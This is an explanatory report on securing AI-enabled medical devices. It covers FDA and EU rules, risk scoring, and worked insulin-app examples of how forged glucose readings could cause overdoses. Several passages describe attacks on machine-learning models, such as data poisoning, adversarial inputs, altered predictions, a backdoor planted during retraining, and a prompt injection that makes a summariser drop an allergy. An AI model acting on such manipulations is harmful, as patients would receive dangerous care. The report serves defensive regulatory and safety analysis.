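The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and cannot predict every failure. The argument is good for errors that affect many patients but much weaker for targeted attacks. If clinicians reviewed a random 1% of outputs and an attacker altered one output for each of ten patients, the review would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the altered outputs.

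Monitoring would still be useful when the developer of the underlying model updates it, because an update could weaken defences that worked in earlier tests. Covington notes that the FDA asks how device manufacturers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Two of the disputes bear on security, although neither is specifically about attacks. In the first, over human review, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the risk rating should account for whether a person checks the output and how qualified that person is. It also opposes treating products as riskier simply because patients use them.

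The second concerns responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The Chamber's proposal could instead shift some of that responsibility to clinicians. If a manufacturer could lower its product's risk rating by adding a clinician's approval, the product might face less testing and the clinician would have more to catch. The lower rating would be justified only if the manufacturer had shown that clinicians stop manipulated outputs in normal use.

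## Tracing an attack to patient harm

A flaw in a Bluetooth link endangers a patient only if someone can use it to change what a device does and that change can cause an injury. Safety engineers usually start from the injury and estimate how likely it is, while security specialists usually start from the flaw and work out who could use it. A manufacturer needs both analyses, and a reliable way to pass findings between them, to decide which attacks it must prevent.

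### Probability in the safety analysis

ISO 14971 rates each risk by severity and probability, and engineers often split the probability in two. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as an app recommending too much insulin, and P₂ is the probability that this situation injures the patient:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worn sensor causes an excessive recommendation on one patient-day in 10,000 (P₁), and that one such recommendation in 20 leads to a seizure (P₂). The probability of a seizure is then one in 200,000 patient-days. The manufacturer compares this probability and the severity of a seizure with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer could lower P₁ with a better sensor and P₂ with a low-glucose alarm.

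Bench tests and complaint records can supply these numbers for a worn sensor, but the numbers are harder to obtain for a trained model. Barbella (2023) reports that American and British standards bodies have published a joint guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

P₁ has no stable value for attacks. The FDA guidance states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, partly because such failures can be intentional. A product may go ten years without an attack and then face hundreds in the week after someone publishes a working method. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer might reasonably accept a software fault that appears only occasionally, but an attacker who learns what triggers the fault could make it happen continuously.

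An attack can also raise P₂. Accidental overdoses happen at all hours, and many patients notice the symptoms and eat some sugar. An attacker could wait until the patient is asleep, so a value of P₂ taken from accident records would be too low.

### Exploitability in place of probability

The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to assess exploitability instead. A common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how close the attacker must get, how complicated the attack is, what login it requires and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed weight, and the weights multiply:

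exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × login × victim's action

The highest possible score is 3.9. The table scores two imaginary flaws in a glucose system.

| Question | Flaw in the Bluetooth link | Flaw in the cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nearby (0.62) | Anywhere on the internet (0.85) |
| Complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Login | None (0.85) | An ordinary user's (0.62) |
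| Victim's action | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Exploitability | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The formula's weights are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, so although it looks like the formula for probability of harm, a score of 2.8 out of 3.9 does not mean a 72% chance of attack. The two flaws get the same score even though the first exposes one patient at a time and the second might expose every user of the service. The manufacturer has to account for that difference when it judges severity.

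Scoring each component separately can be misleading too. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* considers a patient whose glucose meter has a flaw that lets an attacker change readings, and whose phone has a flaw that only lets an attacker view data. The phone's flaw looks minor on its own, but it exposes meal times and recent insulin doses, which would help the attacker choose false readings that the app accepts as plausible.

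An exploitability rating can also go out of date, because attack tools improve. Before a product goes on sale, the FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst about exploitability and add suitable protection, or justify a lower rating for the product's whole life. The second option is difficult for a device that may stay in use for a decade. If a hired tester manages to exploit a flaw, the guidance advises the manufacturer to expect that criminals will find it easier to exploit over time. But if a manufacturer assumes the worst about every flaw, it can use only severity to decide which to fix first.

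### Passing findings between the two analyses

Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, explain how to connect security and safety work. TIR57, a guidance report, describes a security risk process with links to and from the safety process. SW96, a standard, sets requirements for managing security risk over a product's life, within the framework of ISO 14971. The FDA recognised SW96 in October 2023, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA recognizes key consensus standard to support device sponsors addressing cybersecurity concerns* (2023). TechNation, a trade magazine, lists among its main points that manufacturers should use more than one method of protection and ensure that any remaining risk is acceptable.

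The exchange might go as follows for an imaginary glucose app.

| Team | What it finds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A stranger within Bluetooth range can replace the sensor's readings | The model may receive any reading, at any time |
| Safety | A falsely high reading could cause a fatal overdose | The flaw needs the highest severity rating |
| Security | Digital signatures would let the app reject forged readings | The app will now sometimes have no reading |
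| Safety | A patient without readings may miss a dose they need | The app must warn the patient and ask for a finger-prick test |

Completing this table takes both teams, because the security team may not know how much insulin is dangerous and the safety team may not know that a stranger can forge a reading. The last two rows matter because the FDA expects manufacturers to check that a protection against one kind of risk does not create another. It also wants them to explain, in the evidence they submit before sale, how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

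Findings that threaten only the company's business don't need to go to the safety team, but the example of the phone that only leaked data shows that deciding which findings to leave out takes care.

### The AAMI list of machine-learning threats

A security team can report only the threats it has thought of, and teams used to ordinary software may overlook attacks on models. AAMI's 26-page report CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), gives them a checklist. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the report covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently. It supplements SW96, which manufacturers still need for familiar problems such as stolen passwords and outdated operating systems.

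CR515 lists 15 types of threat. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a law firm's summary, names these main groups:

- corrupted training data or model parameters
- inputs designed to mislead the model
- attacks that extract information about the training data
- changes to the model's predictions while it is in use
- compromised software libraries and other outside components

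The fourth group is easy to miss. An attacker can change a recommended dose from one unit to three after the model has calculated it, without deceiving the model, so tests of the model's robustness would not reveal this weakness.

A list of threats helps a team avoid overlooking any, but it doesn't show which threats to a particular product can injure a patient. The same five groups of threats apply to an insulin app and to software that measures bone density, although the possible injuries are very different.

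The FDA's recognition of CR515 took effect on 19 February 2026. Manufacturers don't have to follow it, but Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told Arnett, editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, that he had seen FDA reviewers copy text from other recognised standards into letters about deficient submissions. He also criticised CR515 for not making clear how it fits into manufacturers' existing design process, so two companies could apply it quite differently. This is partly because CR515 was written quickly. AAMI (2026) explains that its committee chose a short consensus report over a full standard because the threats were developing so fast.

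### From a false reading to an overdose

A short calculation shows how a safety team can rate the severity of the harm a forged glucose reading could cause. **This is a simplified illustration, not dosing advice.** It ignores meals, exercise, background insulin and the body's own glucose production.

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, which is also the target, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. An attacker makes the app receive a reading of 200. The app recommends

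(200 − 120) / 40 = 2 units

Two units lower the patient's real glucose from 120 to 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low because people are at risk of acute complications below 70 mg/dL.

More generally, let g be the true glucose, r the reading, t the target and s the fall in glucose per unit. The dose is (r − t) / s, so the patient ends up at

g − s × (r − t) / s = t − (r − g)

The patient ends up below target by r − g, the false part of the reading. Adding 80 to the reading leaves the patient 80 below target, however sensitive they are to insulin.

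Now suppose that separate software limits every dose to one unit. The patient's glucose falls to 120 − 40 = 80 mg/dL. A false reading of 400 would otherwise have produced a seven-unit dose, but with the limit it has the same effect as a reading of 200. The safety team can therefore work out the worst result of a single dose without knowing which reading the attacker will choose.

The cap has to suit the patient. In someone whose glucose falls by 100 per unit, a one-unit dose would lower it from 120 to 20. The patient's starting glucose matters too. Even in the original example, someone whose true glucose was 90 would drop to 50.

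A limit on each dose also fails if the app can keep dosing. *GlucOS* recalculates the dose every five minutes, but insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, and nobody can remove it from the body. If the attacker holds the reading at 200, a second one-unit dose five minutes later would lower the patient's glucose to 40, and a third would bring the calculated level to zero.

Many dosing programs subtract insulin that is still working, but this would not prevent the overdose. After the first unit, the app would predict that the reading of 200 will fall to 160, so it would recommend (160 − 120) / 40 = 1 more unit. The total would again be two units, so the cap would delay the overdose by only five minutes.

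The software also needs a cumulative limit. If it allows no more than L units in total during the time a dose stays active, the patient's glucose cannot fall below g − s × L in this simplified model. A limit of one unit in six hours keeps the patient at or above 80, however many false readings arrive. The limit has to cover the whole time a dose stays active, because a limit of one unit an hour would permit six units in six hours.

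*GlucOS* tested a related limit in simulation. The limit restricts how much more insulin a learned model can give over three hours than a simple formula would have given. The researchers made the model give ten times its normal doses to 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, the patients' time in the healthy glucose range fell from 88.44% to zero, and glucose levels in the examples shown would probably have been fatal. With the limit, time in range fell to 78.22%, still above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. When the model behaved normally, the limit reduced adults' time in range by less than one percentage point.

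This protects against a malicious model but not necessarily against a false reading. The simple formula uses the same sensor, so a forged reading of 200 would raise its dose as well as the model's. Protecting against false readings requires a limit that doesn't depend on the sensor.

Such a limit would sometimes withhold insulin that a patient needs. In this example, someone whose glucose really was 280 would need four units but receive only one. Too little insulin usually takes days to kill, while too much can kill in hours, so a strict limit is safer than a loose one if the app warns the patient. The app could then allow a larger dose after a finger-prick test, if the attacker cannot also alter that result.

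### Working back from unsafe actions

A method called STPA-Sec starts from the harm, whereas the calculation started with one known attack. STPA-Sec adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method for finding ways a system can lose control of something dangerous even when no part has broken. In the false-reading example, the patient can receive an overdose while the model, the app and the pump all work as designed.

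*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sets out five steps. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable, such as a patient's death. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as very low glucose, and list the system's control actions, such as recommending a dose. Next, they work out when each action would be unsafe. Finally, they set constraints that would prevent the harm, such as a limit on cumulative insulin.

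For the fourth step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to insulin and traces them back to possible attacks.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Attack that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The app recommends no insulin when glucose is high | A falsely low reading, or an outage |
| It is wrong | The app recommends two units when the patient needs none | A falsely high reading, or a corrupted model |
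| It comes at the wrong time | A mealtime dose arrives hours after the meal | Delayed messages |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The pump keeps delivering insulin | A blocked command to stop |

Most of these unsafe actions could also result from an ordinary fault, so a security team can build on safety engineers' existing work. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to an automatic insulin controller that learns from experience and found 17 unsafe control actions, including wrong doses caused by inaccurate glucose data. That analysis concerned malfunctions, but a security team could look for ways an attacker might cause each action.

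Starting from the harm also leads to protections that work against several attacks. A dose limit applies whether the cause is a corrupted model or a false reading, so the manufacturer need not predict which one an attacker will choose. However, the method produces a long list of unsafe actions without ranking them, and analysts deliberately ignore existing protections when compiling it. They still need to assess severity and exploitability to decide what to fix first.

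### What researchers found in authorised devices

Mitra and colleagues built a set of tools for this kind of analysis of AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Analysts first use a template to draw the device, everything connected to it and the data that passes between them. Questionnaires help them identify the technology in each part. Software then searches FDA records, vulnerability databases and published research for weaknesses in those technologies and for past accidents with similar products. Finally, a language model drafts ways an attacker might cause a chosen unsafe action.

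The researchers applied this process to d-Nav, the insulin-dosing app. They chose very low glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe action. The tool worked back from these to describe an attack in which an intruder enters the patient's home network through an unpatched router and alters readings on their way to the cloud, causing the model to miscalculate the dose. This was a paper exercise that assumed the patient owned a vulnerable router. The researchers did not attack the product.

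An earlier manual review found that 11 of 15 devices were open to false data. The researchers matched each device's type of model with published attacks and with connected products or networks that could deliver false data. They estimated the worst consequence for each device from its purpose, and these consequences ranged from loss of vision to death.

These judgements are very uncertain. Manufacturers often keep their methods confidential, so the researchers had to guess the type of model for about half of the devices. In their 2024 study, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, they listed an image-recognition network for the diabetes app WellDoc BlueStar. A year later, their best guess was a method that uses decision trees. An attack that works on one may not work on the other, and the researchers acknowledged in the 2024 study that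 a known attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

The proportion, 11 of 15, also cannot represent all authorised devices. The researchers chose the 20 products in the 2024 study to cover different specialties and settings, and selected ones with enough public information. The review is good evidence that connected products create routes to a model in many areas of medicine, but it does not measure how common exploitable devices are.

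Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries of AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. As of April 2025, over 65% of the summaries either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but such mentions have since become more common.

A summary is a poor record of what a company did, because manufacturers send the FDA much more evidence than they publish and the summaries follow no standard format. If a summary does not mention an assessment, the device may still have been assessed. The figure also combines missing information with methods the researchers judged too weak, and it includes products that went on sale long before US law required cybersecurity evidence. It is strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot check a manufacturer's security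 work, but much weaker evidence that the work was poor.

The same study also covers over 1,460 adverse event reports for AI-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries. About 61% involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings. These reports can help a safety team judge what happens to patients when a device receives bad data, but the team cannot use them to predict how often attacks will occur.

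Hallajiyan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, built a tool that automated more of the search and tested it on five devices. The tool returned 165 known vulnerabilities and flagged 57 as possible ways to feed the model false data. Manual review confirmed 36 of the 57 (63.2%), and 14 of those had no fix yet. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities the tool had rejected and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could miss as many as a dozen relevant flaws.

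The tool then wrote an attack scenario for each of the 36 confirmed flaws, and two other language models judged whether every step was correct. Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy, the average of the five devices' scores. Counting every scenario equally gives a lower figure of about 89% (32 of 36), because the eye-disease product IDx-DR had the lowest score, 76.5%, and accounted for 17 of the scenarios. For IDx-DR, the tool took about three minutes to do work that would take a person an estimated five and a half hours. This speed can help a manufacturer repeat the search whenever new flaws are found, but the researchers still recommend a final human review. The tool searches only for published flaws, and only the ten most recent for each technology, so an empty result would not show that a device is secure.

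### One flaw, many patients

A safety analysis usually considers one device and one patient, so it can miss the danger of a shared flaw that makes many devices fail at once.

The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors on the same hospital network all restarting at once. During the restart, none of their patients are being monitored, and there are too few staff to check everyone by hand. The invented numbers below describe a ward with 20 monitors.

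| | Independent faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| How often each monitor fails | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| Average number of failures per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all 20 fail on the same day | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 100 |

An analysis of a single monitor would give both wards the same risk. In the first ward, a nurse can usually sit with the one patient whose monitor has failed. In the second, all 20 monitors fail together, and a patient's heart may stop before a nurse arrives. Each failure is more severe when others happen at the same time, so multiplying one patient's risk by 20 understates the danger.

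The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how their products would resist or respond to an attack that could harm several patients, and says manufacturers may need to assess such risks differently. One attack can affect devices at different sites. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* that the ransomware attack on Elekta's cloud service affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities. They add that manufacturers do not always identify choke points like this service.

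An attack on a shared component can also disable a safeguard for everyone. Suppose that 100,000 people use the glucose app, and that the cumulative insulin limit runs on the same cloud server as the model. An intruder who controls the server could raise the doses and remove the limit for all of them. If the limit runs on each patient's pump instead, the same intrusion could still produce 100,000 bad recommendations, but each pump would block insulin above the limit. That protection would fail if the intruder could use the server to send the pumps new software.

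## What United States law and regulators require

US law requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to plan for vulnerabilities, issue security patches and list their software components. The law gives little detail about how to do this, so the FDA supplies it in guidance, which companies need not follow if they can meet the law another way. Hospitals must separately protect patients' records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

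| Text | Legal force | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law | Companies that ask the FDA to authorise a connected device |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Binding regulation | Device manufacturers |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendation | Makers of devices that contain software, connected or not |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft recommendation | Makers of AI-enabled devices |
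| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding regulation | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors |
| Proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule, January 2025 | None yet | The same organisations |

### The law on connected devices

Congress passed section 524B in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software the manufacturer installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to attack.

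The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. A device meets the condition if it could connect by any means, even if its maker never intended it to, so a Bluetooth link or a USB port for repairs is enough. Hogan Lovells reports that companies are often surprised by how closely the FDA questions them about products whose only connection is a USB port.

The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale. The plan must cover coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher typically reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer warns users and releases a fix.

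The manufacturer must also maintain processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". In the FDA's view, related systems include update servers and connections to hospital networks. The maker of a glucose app must therefore secure both the app and the server that sends its updates.

The law requires manufacturers to patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to patch critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". It doesn't set a number of days for either. The FDA suggests basing the length of the regular cycle mainly on risk, so a surgical robot would normally need a shorter cycle than a connected thermometer. But the agency warns that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach more dangerous equipment.

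Finally, the manufacturer must provide a software bill of materials. The guidance recommends including whether each component's developer still maintains it and when that support will end. Without support, a component with no known flaws today may never receive a fix for one found later.

These duties begin when a company makes a submission to the FDA. A bedside monitor authorised in 2015 doesn't need a vulnerability plan under section 524B unless a later change requires a new submission. The FDA keeps its general safety powers over older devices, but hospitals may use them for years without the documents that a new product would need.

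Even a new submission may require little security evidence if the FDA considers the change unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. Retraining a model might fit that description, although poisoned data could introduce a backdoor during retraining. The FDA still intends to consider known security concerns for any type of change.

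### What the FDA recommends

The FDA has expanded its guidance on security evidence for new devices as the threat has grown. According to RAPS, the guidance went from nine pages in 2014 to 57 in 2023. The version of 3 February 2026 mainly aligns it with the Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect the day before.

That regulation legally makes cybersecurity part of device safety. It requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk and to confirm that a finished design, including its software, works for its intended use. The FDA holds that, for many devices, meeting these duties includes managing security risks. A manufacturer that ignored security could therefore break the regulation even if its product were not a cyber device.

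The guidance sets five security objectives, which the FDA applies explicitly to devices that contain AI or use cloud services:

- authenticity, which includes integrity
- authorisation, meaning that people and programs can do only what their role allows
- availability
- confidentiality
- secure and timely updates

The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the hospital's firewall to keep intruders away from the device.

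The FDA recommends protections against replayed messages, such as a nonce, a number that the system uses only once. Suppose a glucose sensor signs a true reading of 250 mg/dL on Monday afternoon, and an attacker records the message and sends it again that night, when the patient's glucose is 100. The signature is still valid, so an app that checks only the signature would accept the old reading. If the app sends the sensor a new nonce for each reading and the sensor signs the two together, the app can reject the old message because it contains the wrong nonce.

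Some protections against accidents do not work against attackers. Many devices add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, to detect errors caused by electrical noise. The FDA warns against relying on checksums for security. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match, whereas forging a digital signature requires a secret key.

Manufacturers should also submit four kinds of "architecture view", which combine diagrams with explanations. The global system view shows everything connected to the device, including a patient's home network. The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could affect many people at once, such as one that restarts all of a ward's monitors together. The updatability view shows the path of a patch from the company's server to the device, including through any equipment the company does not control. Security use case views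 show how the device is protected during particular functions, such as sounding an alarm or delivering treatment. An FDA reviewer should be able to trace a command between any two parts of the system and see what protects it along the way.

The protections themselves fall into eight categories. The examples below apply the FDA's recommendations to an imaginary glucose system.

| Category | Example |
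|---|---|
| Authentication | The pump checks that each command comes from the patient's own app |
| Authorisation | Someone who steals the patient's password still cannot change the dose limits |
| Cryptography | Breaking into one patient's phone does not reveal the keys to anyone else's |
| Code, data and execution integrity | The app runs only signed software and rejects readings outside safe limits |
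| Confidentiality | The system keeps passwords and cryptographic keys secret |
| Event detection and logging | The system records failed logins and stores the record off the device |
| Resilience and recovery | The pump has a specified way of working when it loses its connection |
| Updates and patches | The company can send a security fix without waiting for the next set of features |

The FDA wants evidence that each protection exists and works. It recommends checking that the product meets its security requirements and that its defences stop the attacks in the threat model. It also recommends looking for vulnerabilities, including flaws that are more dangerous in combination than alone. One method is fuzz testing, which checks whether the software handles malformed data safely.

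The last kind of test is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The manufacturer should report who they were, how independent they were from the designers, how long they spent and what they tried. If testers find nothing, a month of work by outsiders is much stronger evidence of security than two days by the designers' colleagues. If outsiders did the testing, the FDA asks for their original report, which makes it harder to leave out awkward findings. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example every year.

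### How weak security can block a product

Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new product's security can determine whether it passes.

In an FDA example, a manufacturer submits alarm software for a central nursing station, where staff monitor patients from several rooms. Security researchers have recently identified a new threat, and the software lacks the encryption needed to protect against it. The FDA decides that the product carries more risk than its predicate and asks for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, the agency would probably find the product not substantially equivalent, because staff depend on the alarms and an attacker could make them inaccurate. The manufacturer could not then sell the software on the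 basis of that submission.

This example is hypothetical, but it shows that a product can fail on security even if its alarms work perfectly in ordinary tests. It also shows that weak encryption in the predicate does not excuse the same weakness in a new product, because the FDA considers threats that have emerged since it cleared the predicate.

### What the AI draft adds

The February 2026 guidance applies to AI but says little about attacks on models. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers them directly. Its examples of possible attacks include poisoning training data, stealing a model, extracting private data and altering inputs to cause wrong classifications. It does not mention prompt injection.

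The draft would also partly fill a gap in software bills of materials, which contain little information about how a model learned, by having manufacturers describe their training data and methods. Manufacturers that started from a pretrained model would identify the data used to train it and explain how they obtained the model. These descriptions would not reveal a few false images in the training data, but they would give a reviewer a reason to ask how the manufacturer had checked a model from an unknown publisher.

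Under the draft, manufacturers should explain why their security tests suit the risks to the model. At a minimum, they should do fuzz testing and penetration testing, but neither necessarily reveals adversarial examples. For example, an X-ray altered to hide a tumour is still a valid image file, so the software would process it normally and give the wrong answer. A manufacturer could complete both tests without generating any adversarial examples for its model, though a reviewer might then reject its explanation of why the tests were suitable.

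The draft recommends that manufacturers use adversarial training against altered inputs and explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. The explanation is a sensible requirement to suggest because the loss can be large, as it was for Jia and Liao's heart model. The draft also suggests watermarking models to prove who owns them, which is less useful here because a watermark might help a company sue someone who copied its model but would not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

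The draft is still not final. In October 2026 the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It may still be late, as one document on the list was left over from the previous year. The draft already seems to be shaping reviews. Hogan Lovells have seen a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI since the agency published the draft and recognised CR515, the AAMI report on threats to machine learning.

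Section 524B, the February 2026 guidance, and the draft's sections on validation and cybersecurity set no numerical threshold for how well a model must resist adversarial examples. The draft recommends testing how a model performs under foreseeable changes in its inputs, but leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the pass mark. Congress has authorized the FDA to add binding security requirements through regulation, so the agency could require a particular test without a new law.

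### Enforcement after a product is on sale

The FDA can refuse to authorise an insecure product, and it can also take action after authorisation. Failing to maintain the security processes or provide the patches that section 524B requires is a prohibited act under US law. A product may also be unlawful if its instructions leave out security information that users need.

The best-known penalty so far came under a different law, the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the act. The department alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with security vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2023, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them,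 and had falsely stated that its software met cybersecurity standards.

The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine. It maintained that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. This matters for medical devices because harm from a hidden attack may never be discovered, so a law that depended on finding an injured patient would rarely apply.

The settlement is a limited precedent. It did not establish that Illumina was liable, and it concerned ordinary software flaws, not attacks on an AI model. Most of the sales period came before section 524B took effect. The False Claims Act also applies only when government money is involved, and it punishes false statements more readily than weak security, so a company that made no promises about its model's robustness would be harder to pursue.

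### What hospitals must do

The FDA's guidance generally does not treat the loss of private health information as a direct threat to a device's safety or effectiveness. Leaks can still cause serious harm, as the blackmail of Vastaamo's therapy patients showed. HIPAA is the main United States law protecting patients' records.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information. They must assess risks to that information and plan for emergencies such as the loss of a records system. The rule leaves many details to each organisation. For example, a hospital may use an alternative to encryption if it documents why encryption is not reasonable in its circumstances.

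In January 2025 the US health department proposed stricter and more specific HIPAA security requirements, including stronger encryption and password rules. It has since taken the final version off its regulatory agenda, and the change will not come before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic record software. A separate HIPAA rule, covered in the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (a legal review dated 3 December 2026), changes the Privacy Rule to support coordinated care. Hospitals therefore face faster, AI-assisted attacks under the older security requirements.

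### AI that is not a medical device

The table compares what device law and HIPAA require for an insulin-dosing app and for a tool that only transcribes clinical notes. The transcription tool most likely falls outside FDA oversight.

| Question | Insulin-dosing app | Transcription tool |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker show the FDA that it is secure before sale? | Yes | No |
| Must the maker provide security patches? | Yes | No specific duty |
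| Must the maker list its software components? | Yes | No |
| Must someone protect the patient's records? | Yes, if a hospital or its contractor holds them | Yes |
| Must anyone test whether an attack could make its output unsafe? | The FDA recommends testing, with no fixed pass mark | No specific duty |

HIPAA protects information but not the quality of what AI does with it. If a prompt injection makes a summarising tool leave out a penicillin allergy, the original record is still private, accurate and available. The hospital may have met all its HIPAA security duties, yet the next doctor could prescribe penicillin.

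HIPAA also does not cover records once an organisation has properly removed the details that identify patients, and developers often train models on such records. Someone who mislabelled these records could corrupt a model without touching any information that HIPAA protects. HIPAA generally does not apply to a chatbot that a company offers directly to the public, even if people ask it about their medication.

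Device rules provide some indirect protection. The FDA points out that an attacker could use non-device software to interfere with a device, and it expects device manufacturers to plan for this. A glucose monitor's maker should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker compromised a hospital scheduling system on the same network. But this protects only the monitor. The scheduling software's maker has no matching duty to the FDA, and patients may still miss operations if that software fails.

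The federal government also certifies electronic record software. In October 2026 the health department finalised a rule to simplify certification, and it expects the rule to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the changes were much less sweeping than the department first proposed. Where no rule requires security tests or patches, a hospital can still demand them in its contract. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power and specialists to do that, but a small clinic probably has neither.

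### How much to leave to judgement

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer flexible rules that depend on risk. Applying one standard to an unconnected thermometer and an insulin pump would waste money on the thermometer or leave the pump underprotected. Fixed technical rules also go out of date. A 2014 law that named the best encryption method or the most dangerous attack might now require companies to defend against the wrong things.

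A fixed score for robustness could be especially misleading, because a model can resist one attack and fail against another. If regulators had required heart monitors to score highly on resistance to smooth changes alone, developers would have had a reason to build the model that Jia and Liao found had almost no resistance to faint noise.

Critics reply that words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" leave too much to the manufacturer and the individual reviewer. One company might test its model with random noise and another with calculated attacks, and both might call their products robust. Hospitals could not easily tell the difference, because public summaries of authorised devices rarely give enough detail. Lenz made a related complaint about the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI.

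Companies sometimes want more precision too. The EHR Association objects that the proposed HIPAA changes would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming any source. Two hospitals could choose different sources, and a software company serving both might have to satisfy each. Flexible rules can therefore be expensive for the companies they are meant to help, because a company may design its product before it learns what the regulator expects.

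The critics make a stronger case for disclosure than for fixed scores. The FDA could let each manufacturer justify its own pass mark but require it to publish which kinds of attack it tested, what the attacker could access, how large the attacker's changes were and how often the attacks succeeded. Publishing these results would let hospitals compare products and would reveal whether a manufacturer had tested its model only against random noise, without explaining how to carry out an attack.

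## What European law and standards require

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to address attacks on AI models, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples. It does not specify how well a system must resist these attacks, and it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, AI-enabled devices have to meet the security requirements of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which cover hacking in general but do not mention attacks on AI.

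### The two duties in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI in every sector. This legal category includes most AI-enabled medical devices, but also AI that sorts job applications or marks exams, so the article contains nothing specific to patients. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It covers accidents in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

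| | Errors and faults | Unauthorised interference |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Strength of the duty | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks |
| Measures | Backups and fail-safe plans, for example | Where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
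| Glucose example | A patient sleeps on the sensor, which lowers its readings | An intruder replaces the sensor's readings |

A measure that satisfies the first duty may not satisfy the second. A spare glucose sensor helps when the main one comes loose, but if both send readings through the same phone, an intruder who controls the phone can falsify both sets of readings.

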